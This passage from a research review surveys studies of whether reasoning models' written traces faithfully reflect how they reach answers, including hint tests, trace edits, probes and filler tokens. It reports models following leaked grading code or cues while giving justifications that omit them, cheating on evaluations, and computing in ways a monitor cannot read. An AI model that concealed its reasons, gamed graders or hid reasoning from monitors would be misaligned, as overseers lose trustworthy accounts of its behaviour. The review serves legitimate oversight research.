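| Anthropic | The trace mentions a hint that the model used | 39% |
| Mehta | Keywords appear, whether or not the hint had any effect | 32.3% |
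| Young, Sonnet as judge | The trace treats the hint as a reason for the answer | 74.8% |
| Young, keywords, then a panel of judges | Keywords appear, or most of the panel says the hint was a reason | 94.8% |
| Cornish and Rogers, harmful hints | The model explicitly acknowledges the hint | 94.6% |
| Cornish and Rogers, helpful hints | The model reports the hint | Under 2% |

The cues account for part of this. Young's were more explicit than Anthropic's, which may have made them easier to notice and mention. The choice of judge also matters a great deal. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces. A list of 38 keyword patterns gave a disclosure rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to check the traces the list didn't flag raised the rate to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, judging whether the hint was a reason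 for the answer, gave 69.7%.

The disagreement was largest for cues that appealed to an expert's opinion, where the panel method gave 97.3% and Sonnet 53.9%. In a typical case, the model notes in its trace that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry, and says it also arrives at B. The keyword list counts this as disclosure, but Sonnet does not, because the model presents its analysis as independent. Both verdicts are defensible. The trace does mention the professor, but the claim of independence is probably false, since the model switched to B only after the professor's remark appeared. The choice of method also affects how models compare, with Qwen3.5-27B ranking first of the 12 under the panel method and seventh under Sonnet.

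*hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on* gives an example in which two judges disagreed about the same trace. R1 had to say what doctors should do when a mentally competent 87-year-old woman refuses insulin. In the trace, R1 repeatedly concludes that they should respect her refusal, which is option C. But it also keeps returning to leaked grading code that accepts only B, and at one point it decides to go along with the code. The trace ends on C, but R1 then answers B and gives a new justification that doesn't mention the code. Claude Opus 4.8 called the trace faithful, while Claude 3 Opus, an older model, called it unfaithful on the ground that R1 had argued against using the code.

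With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, R1's overall rate was close to the 39% that Anthropic had published. It was much higher with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, so the higher figures from 2026 may be partly due to newer judges. However, the post did not fully reproduce Anthropic's results, because R1 also followed incorrect hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported.

Training also affects whether models disclose a cue's influence. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested OLMo 3 at four points in its training. After supervised fine-tuning, the model followed cues most often but also disclosed them most often. It would derive the correct answer, notice the conflict with the cue, and write that it was going with the cue anyway. After preference training, it followed fewer cues but more often built an argument that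 led to the cued answer and presented the result as its own. Reinforcement learning reduced cue-following further but did not restore the earlier level of disclosure. These results come from one family of models and may not hold for other training methods, though Chua and Evans also found some evidence that training with reward models makes models less likely to describe a cue's influence.

### Artificial cues, easy cues and harder ones

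Anthropic acknowledges that its scenarios were contrived, because ordinary questions don't include the answer. Such scenarios may make unfaithful explanations look more common than they are, but models also give them when nobody has planted a cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests whether models give the same answer to contradictory questions. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again when the rivers are swapped, and give a different argument each time. The two arguments can't both explain what the model did. Reasoning models do this less often than other models, but they still do it.

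A more serious objection is that the cues are too easy to use. Copying a letter from an answer key takes no working out, so a model can do it without writing anything down. Most behaviour that people want to monitor, such as planning sabotage, takes more thought. Anthropic raises this possibility too, noting that its tasks were not hard enough to require written reasoning.

The main evidence that this matters is METR's August 2025 clue experiments, in which models almost never hid both a complex clue and the work needed to use it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes more generally that automated monitoring detects complex reasoning more reliably than simple reasoning.

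METR's result is much higher than Anthropic's 25%, partly because its standard was more lenient. METR used harder clues, but it tested whether a monitor could detect the use of a clue, while Anthropic tested whether the trace acknowledged it. The trace in which the model credited the clue to a dream would fail Anthropic's test but passes METR's.

Dhoot and colleagues varied the cue while keeping the standard fixed. They repeated an experiment that Emmons and colleagues had run on Google's Gemini models, using 11 models from six families and GPQA questions that each model could usually answer correctly. The simple cue was a tag that gave a wrong answer. The complex cue was a rule, such as modular arithmetic, that the model had to work through to get a wrong answer. They measured how often a model followed the cue without acknowledging it, then subtracted how often it chose the same option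 without a cue.

For simple cues, this excess ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex cues, it fell close to zero for most models and to about 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex cues often, but almost always acknowledged them. This supports the objection fairly well. However, the experiment can't distinguish a model that fails to work out the rule from one that becomes less likely to follow a cue once it has to write it out. Six of the 11 models are Gemini, GPT and Claude models that normally return only summaries of their traces, so the summariser may have left out some acknowledgements.

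Dhoot and colleagues tested five kinds of complex cue, and some models could work some of them out without writing anything. Even then, the rate of silent following never rose above 30%. The models often disclosed cues they could have used silently, which the objection doesn't predict and which suggests that they tend to disclose cues even when they don't need to.

METR's report provides less artificial evidence. By monitoring reasoning traces, METR caught models cheating on its own evaluation tasks, and the traces showed that the models knew users would not want this. That is encouraging compared with Anthropic's finding that models almost never mentioned the shortcut they had learned to exploit. But the report covers only cheating that left signs in the trace, so it can't show how much METR missed.

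Zaman and Srivastava raise the remaining objection, that a trace that omits a cue may be incomplete rather than false. They tested this by sampling many traces for each question. When the cue was a professor's suggestion, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it reached nearly 90% for one small Gemma model. Sampling more traces made little difference when the cue came from answer-key tags.

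The 90% figure depends on having 16 attempts, and a monitor usually has only one trace to read. A model that mentions the cue in just 13% of its traces would mention it at least once in 16 independent attempts about 90% of the time. The result does show that the model could mention the professor and often didn't, which is equally consistent with an incomplete trace and with selective reporting. More samples can't show whether the rest of the trace is true. The hint test changes only the prompt, so testing whether the answer depends on the written steps requires editing the trace.

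## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered a model's written reasoning in four ways to see whether its answers changed. They tested a chat model with 175 billion weights, not a reasoning model, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's traces averaged only four sentences.

In one question, 30% of a population own at least one TV, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model must work out what share of the population has at least four. In its written reasoning, the model multiplies the two figures and gets 7.2%. In one test, the researchers cut reasoning like this short after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. In another, they had a language model rewrite one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. When the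 mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model got 6%, which was not one of the answer options, and chose 4.67%. The researchers also tried rewording the reasoning and replacing it with a row of dots.

Rewording the trace had little effect on accuracy, which suggests that the wording did not carry a hidden code. The dots gave no improvement over an empty trace, so this model gained nothing from extra tokens alone. The effects of cutting the trace and inserting mistakes varied widely by task. The last two columns below show roughly what share of answers changed, averaged over the positions of the cut or mistake.

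| Task | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

An answer can depend on a trace even when the trace barely improves accuracy or reduces it. On LogiQA the trace raised accuracy by only one point, yet it changed the answer more often than on any task except AQuA. On HellaSwag the model used its trace, and this lowered its accuracy.

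On seven of the eight tasks, writing a trace changed the answers of a 13-billion-weight model more often than those of the 175-billion-weight model. A model that can already answer a question without a trace relies on the trace less. A low score therefore applies only to one model on one task, and the same model may rely heavily on its trace when the questions are harder.

### Why an answer can survive a damaged trace

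Many traces include the final answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) argues that a model reading a finished trace mostly follows this answer. If an experimenter corrupts a calculation in the middle but leaves "the answer is 12" at the end, the model may still answer 12, even if it could not have written that line without the calculation.

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata found in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) that reasoning models can also detect the damage. They took nine open-weight reasoning models and 600 mathematics problems that all nine had solved. They edited each model's trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and sampled eight continuations from each edited trace. The seven kinds of edit included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact and a paragraph from Wikipedia. In most conditions, a majority of the continuations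 still reached the right answer on nearly every problem.

One problem asks for a two-digit number such that putting a 5 in front of it gives 12 less than nine times the number. (The answer is 64, since 564 = 9 × 64 − 12.) After the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by 9, the model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the equation. After they inserted a passage about slavery and the US Constitution, the model restated that its problem was about a two-digit number.

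The 2023 test would count these answers as independent of the trace because they did not change, even though the model rejected the false rule in writing and used the repaired trace. An unchanged answer is therefore weaker evidence of independence in reasoning models than in the older model, which seldom had room to correct itself in four sentences.

About 15% of sentences in undamaged traces expressed doubt. That share rose sharply after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences. Rewording, however, reduced it to about 7% and lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit. The models continued in the more assured style of the rewritten text and seem to have checked themselves less. Wording thus affects reasoning models in a way that it did not in 2023, though probably not because it contains a hidden code.

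Recovering from the Wikipedia paragraph also lengthened traces by 53% to 665%, depending on the model. The ability of the model continuing a trace mattered more than the trace's quality. The strongest model succeeded on 97% of problems when it continued the weakest model's damaged traces, while the weakest succeeded on 67% when it continued the strongest model's traces. The experiment included only problems that every model could solve, so the results probably overstate how well models recover on problems near their limits.

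Some answers depend on the trace as a whole but hardly at all on the claims a reader would think important. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) tested a chemistry model, Chem-R, on tasks such as turning a description into a molecule. The experimenters corrupted the traces' statements about functional groups, the clusters of atoms that largely determine how a molecule reacts. This made only 7% of correct answers wrong, compared with 2.3% when they substituted synonyms. Swapping the entire trace changed about 30%.

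Newer versions of the tests measure probabilities, which can move even when the answer stays the same. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026), Liu, Williams-King and colleagues compare the probability *p* of the original answer after the trace with its probability *q* when the model has to answer without one:

*necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)*

The score is near 1 when the answer becomes very improbable without the trace and near 0 when the trace makes no difference. If *p* is 90% and *q* is 10%, the score is 0.91. But when both probabilities are high, a small drop can score higher than a larger one. A fall from 99% to 97% scores 0.50, while a fall from 90% to 75% scores 0.46, so a fairly high score does not always mean that the model needed its trace.

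None of these scores makes a good training target. *CRoS* (2026) reports that models rewarded for changing their answers when the trace is cut short tended to write shorter, less informative traces.

### Probes, forced answers and a monitor

Cutting a trace short and forcing the model to answer shows what it would say at that point. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combined these forced answers with a probe and a monitor on DeepSeek-R1 and the larger gpt-oss model. The probe predicted the model's final answer from its activations so far. The monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option the model had settled on, or replied "N/A" if the text did not indicate one.

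Ordinary probes, which read the activations at a single token, did little better than chance. The probe that worked combined activations from the whole text so far and learned which tokens to weight most heavily.

If the probe and the forced answer both identify the final answer long before the monitor can, the model is still writing as though undecided after its answer is available. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. They tested for it on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and on GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA.

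On MMLU, probes and forced answers were accurate from the beginning of the trace, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods started much closer to chance and improved gradually. To measure this difference, Boppana and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's accuracy over the trace and compared the slopes. A difference in slope near zero means that accuracy from the text and from the internal measurement rose at about the same rate.

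| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On hard questions, the gap nearly disappears for R1 but only halves for gpt-oss, so difficulty doesn't fully explain it. Model size also mattered. In smaller models trained on R1's outputs, the probe generally could not predict the final answer until later, and for the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, its accuracy started near chance even on MMLU.

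"Performative" may be too strong a word for some of this reasoning. One MMLU question asks what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted R1's final answer with more than 90% confidence before R1 wrote anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change. Those steps could be performative, but a person who is 90% sure of an answer may also check it, and a check can be genuine even if it changes nothing.

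A question about Python shows why such checks can matter. The probe's confidence in one option rose to 90% as R1 worked through the choices. At step 38, R1 wrote that the question specified Python 3, where the code behaves differently, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed. Stopping the trace at 90% would have given the wrong answer.

The monitor's instructions also widen the gap. The monitor can be right only once the text points to an option, and R1's training doesn't reward R1 for stating a first guess.

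Still, most of the later text on easy questions made no difference to the answer. Stopping R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence on MMLU saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens and also kept 97%. (The paper's abstract gives other figures, savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy.)

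Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a similar pattern in several families of reasoning models. They measured the probabilities of the possible answers after each step. The models usually switched sharply from temporary guesses to one stable answer, often in a single step and well before the trace ended. Stopping at the switch shortened traces by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy, and developers could also train models to omit the later text. But these results give no reason to think that the steps before the switch had no effect on the answer, since it was not yet stable.

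### Answers available before the first word

On some questions, a probe can predict a model's answer before the model starts writing its trace. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso trained probes to predict the answers of five small chat models, none of them a reasoning model, to four kinds of yes-or-no question. The probes used the activations at the last token of the prompt. Each probe's score is how often it would rank a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing scores 0.5. The probes scored about 0.99 or higher on anachronisms and social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 on sports, and 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where writing a trace helped the models most.

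A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Cox and colleagues turned each probe's direction into a steering vector and added it while the model wrote. This flipped more answers than random vectors of the same size. In one case, the steered model changed its answer about the footballer Lionel Messi and supported the new one by writing that he is a basketball player. In others, the model stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that did not follow.

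Those inconsistent traces suggest that the vector could change the answer without acting through the written argument. However, Cox and colleagues also added the vector while the model wrote the answer, so it may have changed the answer directly at that point. When they repeated the experiment on one reasoning model, the probes had some success, but steering flipped few answers.

Cox and colleagues call the early answers pre-committed, but the models did not always keep them. Replacing the trace with "..." changed 20% or fewer of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with a misleading trace changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model, even though the probes for that task were almost perfect. The models did not need a trace to find the answer, but a misleading one could change it. Removing a trace and contradicting it can therefore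 give opposite results, so it takes at least two tests to tell whether an answer depends on the trace.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning models that decide whether to call a tool. A probe predicted the decision with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any tokens. Steering along the probe's direction flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. After a flip, the models often wrote reasoning that justified the new decision instead of resisting it.

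Models do not always encode their answers early, although *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) treats this as an established result. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model to decide whether to step into a conversation. When the model reasoned first, a probe did little better than a text-only classifier until the end of the trace, where the probe's accuracy rose sharply. In a version that decided without reasoning, the decision was already encoded at the end of the prompt, where the probe scored 0.997. At least some reasoning models therefore seem to reach their decisions while they write.

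### When a model writes "wait"

Backtracking looks like the clearest sign that a model is using its written steps to work something out. Boppana and colleagues used their monitor to mark every step where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation on MMLU questions. The probe was at least 90% confident from beginning to end in 215 of 522 traces. The marked steps made up about 2.0% of all steps in those traces, compared with 4.5% in the rest.

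The paper's abstract says such turns occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's confidence, but its figures support the weaker claim that they are about half as common when the answer already seems settled. The turns also did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's confidence. On MMLU, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider shortly after a jump in confidence. This was not true on GPQA-Diamond, and in gpt-oss the written turns tended to come before the change in confidence.

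In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) tested whether it helps a model to change strategy while reasoning. They trained models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights using the same kind of reinforcement learning as R1, and collected more than a million traces on mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way. GPT-4o classified 6.3% of the traces as containing a change of strategy.

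In the smallest model, traces with a change of strategy were right 2.6% of the time, and traces without one were right 16.4% of the time. This comparison exaggerates the harm, because the changes were most common on Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved either way. On mathematics alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%, and comparing attempts at the same problem shrinks the gap to about 8 percentage points. On crosswords, traces with a change were right more often (20.1% against 9.6%), but the difference could easily be due to chance once attempts at the same problem are compared.

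These numbers are consistent with a model changing strategy when an attempt is going badly, so they do not establish that the change made things worse. Fewer than 2% of samples met a stricter definition of an "aha" moment, which required that the model had always done badly on the problem, had rarely changed strategy on it before, and now did better in traces where it changed strategy.

When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro ran the mathematics problems again with an added sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider", accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second run turned 50,574 wrong answers right and 23,500 right answers wrong. In the editing experiments on logic problems by von Recum and colleagues, adding "Wait" after an edit also improved recovery, by about 20 points when the edit was made near the beginning and was the start of an unrelated trace. So written reconsideration can improve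 answers, even if these models seldom used it well on their own. However, the models in the "aha" study were weak reasoners, and training had raised the smallest one's mathematics score only from 31% to 35%.

### The advantage of a single step

Editing one step of a trace usually has little effect on accuracy. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), replacing an ordinary step with unrelated text from another trace lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. But a model can often restore a missing step in its next line, so the small drop does not show that the original step was useless.

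Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, left the trace intact and measured how much each step changed the model's chances. Let *s* be the prompt and all the steps so far, and let *a* be the next step. V(*s*) is the probability that the model will end with a particular answer if it continues from *s*. Q(*s*, *a*) is that probability once the model has written *a*. The importance of the step is its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

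*A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)*

The particular answer can be the correct one or, as in most of the paper, the model's final answer. Nobody can read V or Q directly from the network, so Du and colleagues estimated them with rollouts, sampling 50 continuations from each point and counting how many ended in that answer.

V(*s*) is the average of Q(*s*, *a*) over all the steps that the model might write next, weighted by their probabilities. Advantages at any point therefore average to zero, and a step has a positive advantage only if it is better than what the model would typically have written there. Writing a step also turns one state into the next, so Q(*s*, *a*) is simply V at the next state. If we add up the advantages along a whole trace, everything cancels except the two ends:

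*sum of advantages = V(end) − V(start)*

When the answer in question is the one the model gave, V(end) is close to 1. If V starts at 0.95, it can rise by at most 0.05 overall, although it may fall and recover along the way.

The paper's main example compares two sentences that look equally important in a long trace on a competition geometry problem. At step 220, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and would check again. Its chance of reaching its final answer did not change. At step 305, it wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. This led it to find a sign error, and its chance of reaching the final answer rose from about 52% (roughly 26 of 50 rollouts) to about 94% (roughly 47 of 50), an advantage of 0.42.

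Fifty rollouts give only a rough estimate. When the true probability is one half, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, or about 10 for the difference between two such estimates. Du and colleagues therefore pooled neighbouring steps and looked for lasting jumps in the probability. They called a step consequential if it was at least 95% likely to have moved the probability by more than 10 points. Most of their traces came from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and the reasoning mode switched off. In the smallest model, about 1.8% of the steps were consequential.

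Measuring advantage can also add detail to a hint test. Du and colleagues gave the smallest model, with reasoning on, 100 accounts of personal disputes and asked whether the writer of each was in the wrong. Without a cue, 58% of the traces contained a consequential step, compared with 15% when a cue favoured the writer. The model agreed with that cue 95% of the time. In most of those traces, the cue seems to have determined the verdict before the model wrote any argument for it.

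### Finding the important steps from the text

Du and colleagues then tested whether other language models could pick out the consequential steps by reading. The judges were models with no special training, and the critics were models trained on the measured values in 80% of the data. The score is higher when a model ranks consequential steps above the rest, and a random ranking scores about 0.02. Even a perfect model could not score 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts. The researchers estimated a realistic ceiling by using half of the rollouts to predict labels based on the other half or on the full set.

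| | Traces ending in a correct answer | Traces ending in an incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained critics | 0.065–0.10 | 0.28–0.30 |
| Ceiling | 0.51–0.64 | About 0.6 |

Critics reached about half the ceiling on incorrect answers and less than a fifth on correct ones. The best untrained judge, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, scored about a ninth of the ceiling. The critics may have succeeded on incorrect answers partly because a wrong answer often appears suddenly in the line that states it, which is an easy pattern to spot. On correct answers, only 8% to 16% of the steps that the stronger critics ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential.

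This is good evidence against judging a step's importance by how it reads, but much weaker evidence that traces are unfaithful. The advantage of a step depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which the step's text doesn't show. Both self-checks in the geometry trace could accurately record what the network was doing, even though only one found an error.

A step can be indispensable and still have no advantage. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression and reaches the right answer from any point in its trace. Its probability of answering correctly is already 1, so writing down an intermediate result does not raise it. Similarly, a model that always writes the remainder 147 when finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 gains no advantage from doing so, though it might fail if it had to continue without that remainder.

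### Resampling and blocked attention

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, had already used rollouts to measure how much each sentence mattered. They studied 20 traces by a 14-billion-weight model trained on R1's outputs, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten hard mathematics problems. For every sentence, they sampled 100 rollouts that kept it and 100 that started just before it. They dropped rollouts from the second set if the model wrote much the same sentence again. They then compared the two sets of final answers using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Unlike advantage, KL divergence has no sign, so it can show that a sentence shifted the answers but not whether they moved toward the right one.

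By this measure, sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty mattered most. When measured with forced answers, sentences that did calculations mattered most. These findings are compatible because a calculation lets the model reach the answer, but a model that has chosen its plan will usually do the calculation anyway.

Rollouts measure a sentence's total effect, including its effect through the later text it leads the model to write. To isolate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues prevented all later tokens from attending to one sentence, then measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial, since rollouts are noisy and the methods measure partly different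 things. The correlation is still too low for either method to replace the other. Blocking attention also puts the network in a condition that never occurs in normal use.

The attention scores provide some support for this. Some attention heads, the units that do the scoring within a layer, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and these again tended to be plans, doubts and checks. Disabling those heads reduced accuracy more than disabling randomly chosen heads. But a sentence's position in the trace also affects these scores, which makes them harder to interpret.

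In one of the traces, the model calculates how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first allows four binary digits for each of the five digits, which makes 20. But the first 6 needs only three (110), because its leading zero doesn't count, so the correct answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model starts converting the number to decimal. It gets 419,430 and uses that to calculate the correct answer of 19.

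Under resampling, the chance of a correct answer falls steadily over sentences 6 to 12 and jumps at sentence 13. Blocking attention shows that sentence 12, where the model starts to recheck its answer of 20, directly affects the two later sentences that identify and explain the conflict with 19. Forcing an answer does not reveal the importance of sentence 13, because at that point the model has written a good plan but has no result yet.

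### A high value at the first step

Du and colleagues also tracked V over whole traces, this time for the correct answer. In the smallest Qwen3 model, V stayed confidently above one half from start to finish in 24% of traces with the reasoning mode off and 61% with it on. With the reasoning mode off, the share rose from 25% in the smallest model to 39% in the largest. They infer that reasoning and larger size help by ensuring that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins".

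V(*s*) is the probability that the model will reach the answer after writing the rest of its reasoning, so it can be high before the model has the answer. A model that always carries out Euclid's algorithm correctly has a V of 1 before it writes the first remainder, even if it has computed nothing yet. To find out whether the answer is already available at *s*, we need F(*s*), the probability that the model gives the answer when forced to respond at that point.

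Experiments show that V and F can differ widely. Liu and colleagues chose three kinds of puzzle that a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model answered correctly less than 20% of the time without a trace and more than 90% of the time with one, so before the first step the average F was below 0.2 and the average V was above 0.9. Sentence 13 of the base-16 trace shows the same gap within a single problem.

The effect of the reasoning mode supports the same conclusion. Turning it on changes the prompt slightly and lets the same network write a much longer trace. If the model had solved these problems before it responded, a longer trace should have made little difference to how often V started high. The more natural explanation is that long reasoning succeeds more reliably, and V at the first step already reflects that higher success rate.

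A low F may only mean that interrupting the model to force an answer disrupted it. In the smaller models trained on R1's outputs, Boppana and colleagues found that forced answers were less accurate than probes, possibly because the prompt that forces an answer is unlike anything the model would write itself. A high F shows that the model can produce the answer from that point in a few forward passes, but not that it produced its final answer that way, since a model can have an answer available at the start and still give a different one if its trace leads there.

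Given both measurements, "solved before the response begins" fairly describes many MMLU questions, where R1's forced answers were accurate from the start. The description fits GPQA-Diamond poorly, because R1's forced answers there began much nearer to chance and improved as it wrote.

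## Reasoning text as working memory

The improvement in R1's forced answers on hard questions suggests that its text contributed to them. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) propose that the text serves as memory. They compare a model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered the room. In each interval, the person can read the board, think, and add one word. The person would write down intermediate results, leave out most of the mental arithmetic behind them, and perhaps use abbreviations that nobody else could follow.

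### The argument for treating a trace as state

Let *S*₀ be the user's prompt, *S*ₖ the text after *k* steps, and *M* one forward pass, including the choice of a token. Then

*Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)*

where ⊕ means adding the new token to the end.

Levy and colleagues argue from two premises. *M* can do only as much work in each call as the network's layers allow, and nothing except *S*ₖ passes from one call to the next, so any result that a later call needs must be in the text or computable from it. They infer that the trace is what computer scientists call a state, the information a process needs in order to continue. A state only has to contain what the next step will use, in a form the process can read. It need not record what has happened, as a log does, and many different computations can lead to the same state. A trace can therefore be essential to a correct answer without describing how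 the model reached it.

Their example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes from counting problems and begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number after the first is a sum of products of the earlier ones, so 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A program that adds one number per call needs the whole list so far, but the list doesn't contain the formula. If the program computed two numbers per call and wrote only the second, the list would be 1, 5, 42. If it added ten to each number it wrote and subtracted ten from each number it read, the list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and anyone who took those numbers literally would be wrong.

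Only the last of these lists lacks correspondence. Every number in the original list is a quantity that the program computes and uses, and the shortened list only leaves some of them out. A trace can therefore be both a state and faithful. The argument from state establishes only that a trace need not describe the computation. Levy and colleagues go further and assume from the start that traces are not faithful explanations, citing hint tests and tests that damage the trace. Those experiments support the weaker claim that traces are often incomplete and sometimes false.

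### What stored activations carry

The premise that only tokens pass between calls seems to conflict with how attention works. When a transformer processes a new token, attention reads the key-value cache, which stores activations from every earlier position.

Levy and colleagues reply that the cache only saves time. If the software deleted it, the network could recompute every stored number from the text, so the text already determines everything in the cache. This is correct, but it doesn't tell us how much a reader can learn from the text. Suppose a token is a dot and the activations at its position encode a partial sum. The network can recompute the sum from the question, but a person can't read it from the dot.

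In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested whether models use such hidden results. They gave DeepSeek V3 questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", followed by 100 dots, and made it answer immediately. They paired questions that added the same number to different facts, and replaced the stored activations at one question's dots with those from the other. Although the dots were the same in both questions, this raised the other question's answer from about 96th to about 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and in 13% of pairs the model gave that answer.

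Stored activations carry working results from one position to the next, so the premise holds only in a narrower form. Tokens are the only way for results from the last layer to get back to the first, so stored activations can't lengthen the chain of dependent steps. DeepSeek V3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 129,000, so a token can convey at most 17 bits, while the network computes about 7,000 numbers at each of some 60 layers for every position.

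### Filler tokens

If activations can hold working results at any position, a model might benefit from extra tokens that mean nothing. Lanham and colleagues found no such benefit in 2023 when they replaced a model's trace with dots. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that the transformer architecture does allow it. They trained a four-layer transformer on 3SUM, a puzzle that asks whether any three digit strings in a list add up to a multiple of ten in every column. For 05, 75, 22 and 13, the answer is yes, because the last three add up to 10 in both columns.

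The model learned to solve the puzzle perfectly when a row of dots came before the answer. Without the dots it did badly on longer lists, even after five times as many training steps. Pfau and colleagues describe how the dots could help. One layer would add a different pair of strings at each dot, and the next would search the list for a third string that completes the sum. The network would then check at the answer token whether any search succeeded. It can process all the pairs at once because none depends on the result for another.

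The model learned to use dots only when its training also included written solutions that listed the sums of pairs. It did not learn to use them from written solutions whose later steps depended on earlier ones, as in most human reasoning.

Newer language models benefit from filler without any such training. In the 2025 post *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt made Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition mathematics problems without written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when a meaningless sequence of numbers preceded the answer. Brauer and colleagues found that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations, but only from 21% to 24% on adding two numbers it had to recall, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon.

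They also decoded some of what the model computed at the dots by applying the network's output layer to activations from earlier layers. The first atomic number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

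The benefit of filler varies with the model, the task and the kind of filler. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, mostly in smaller models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that filler helped a large Qwen3 model on a task about counting variables but not on an arithmetic task, where accuracy stayed near zero. On multiplication, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 points, while the names of animals or fruits reduced it to almost zero. Filler did not work as well as ordinary written reasoning.

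Given these results, a trace that improves accuracy may do so partly by giving the network more positions to compute in, so the improvement alone is not evidence that the model uses the meaning of the words. It is still unknown whether ordinary traces also work this way. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts, but only after Brauer and colleagues gave it examples and told it not to reason in words.

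Unlike words, dots can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first, because the next token is always a dot, whatever the network has computed. The network could process all the dots at the same time, so they don't lengthen the longest chain of dependent steps.

### Search traces from the wrong maze

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used traces that a program could check, because natural language is hard to check line by line. The researchers trained transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. In the training data, each path came after a record of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and repeatedly picks the one with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance left. The trace records each cell that A* adds to the list or finishes with, along with both distances.

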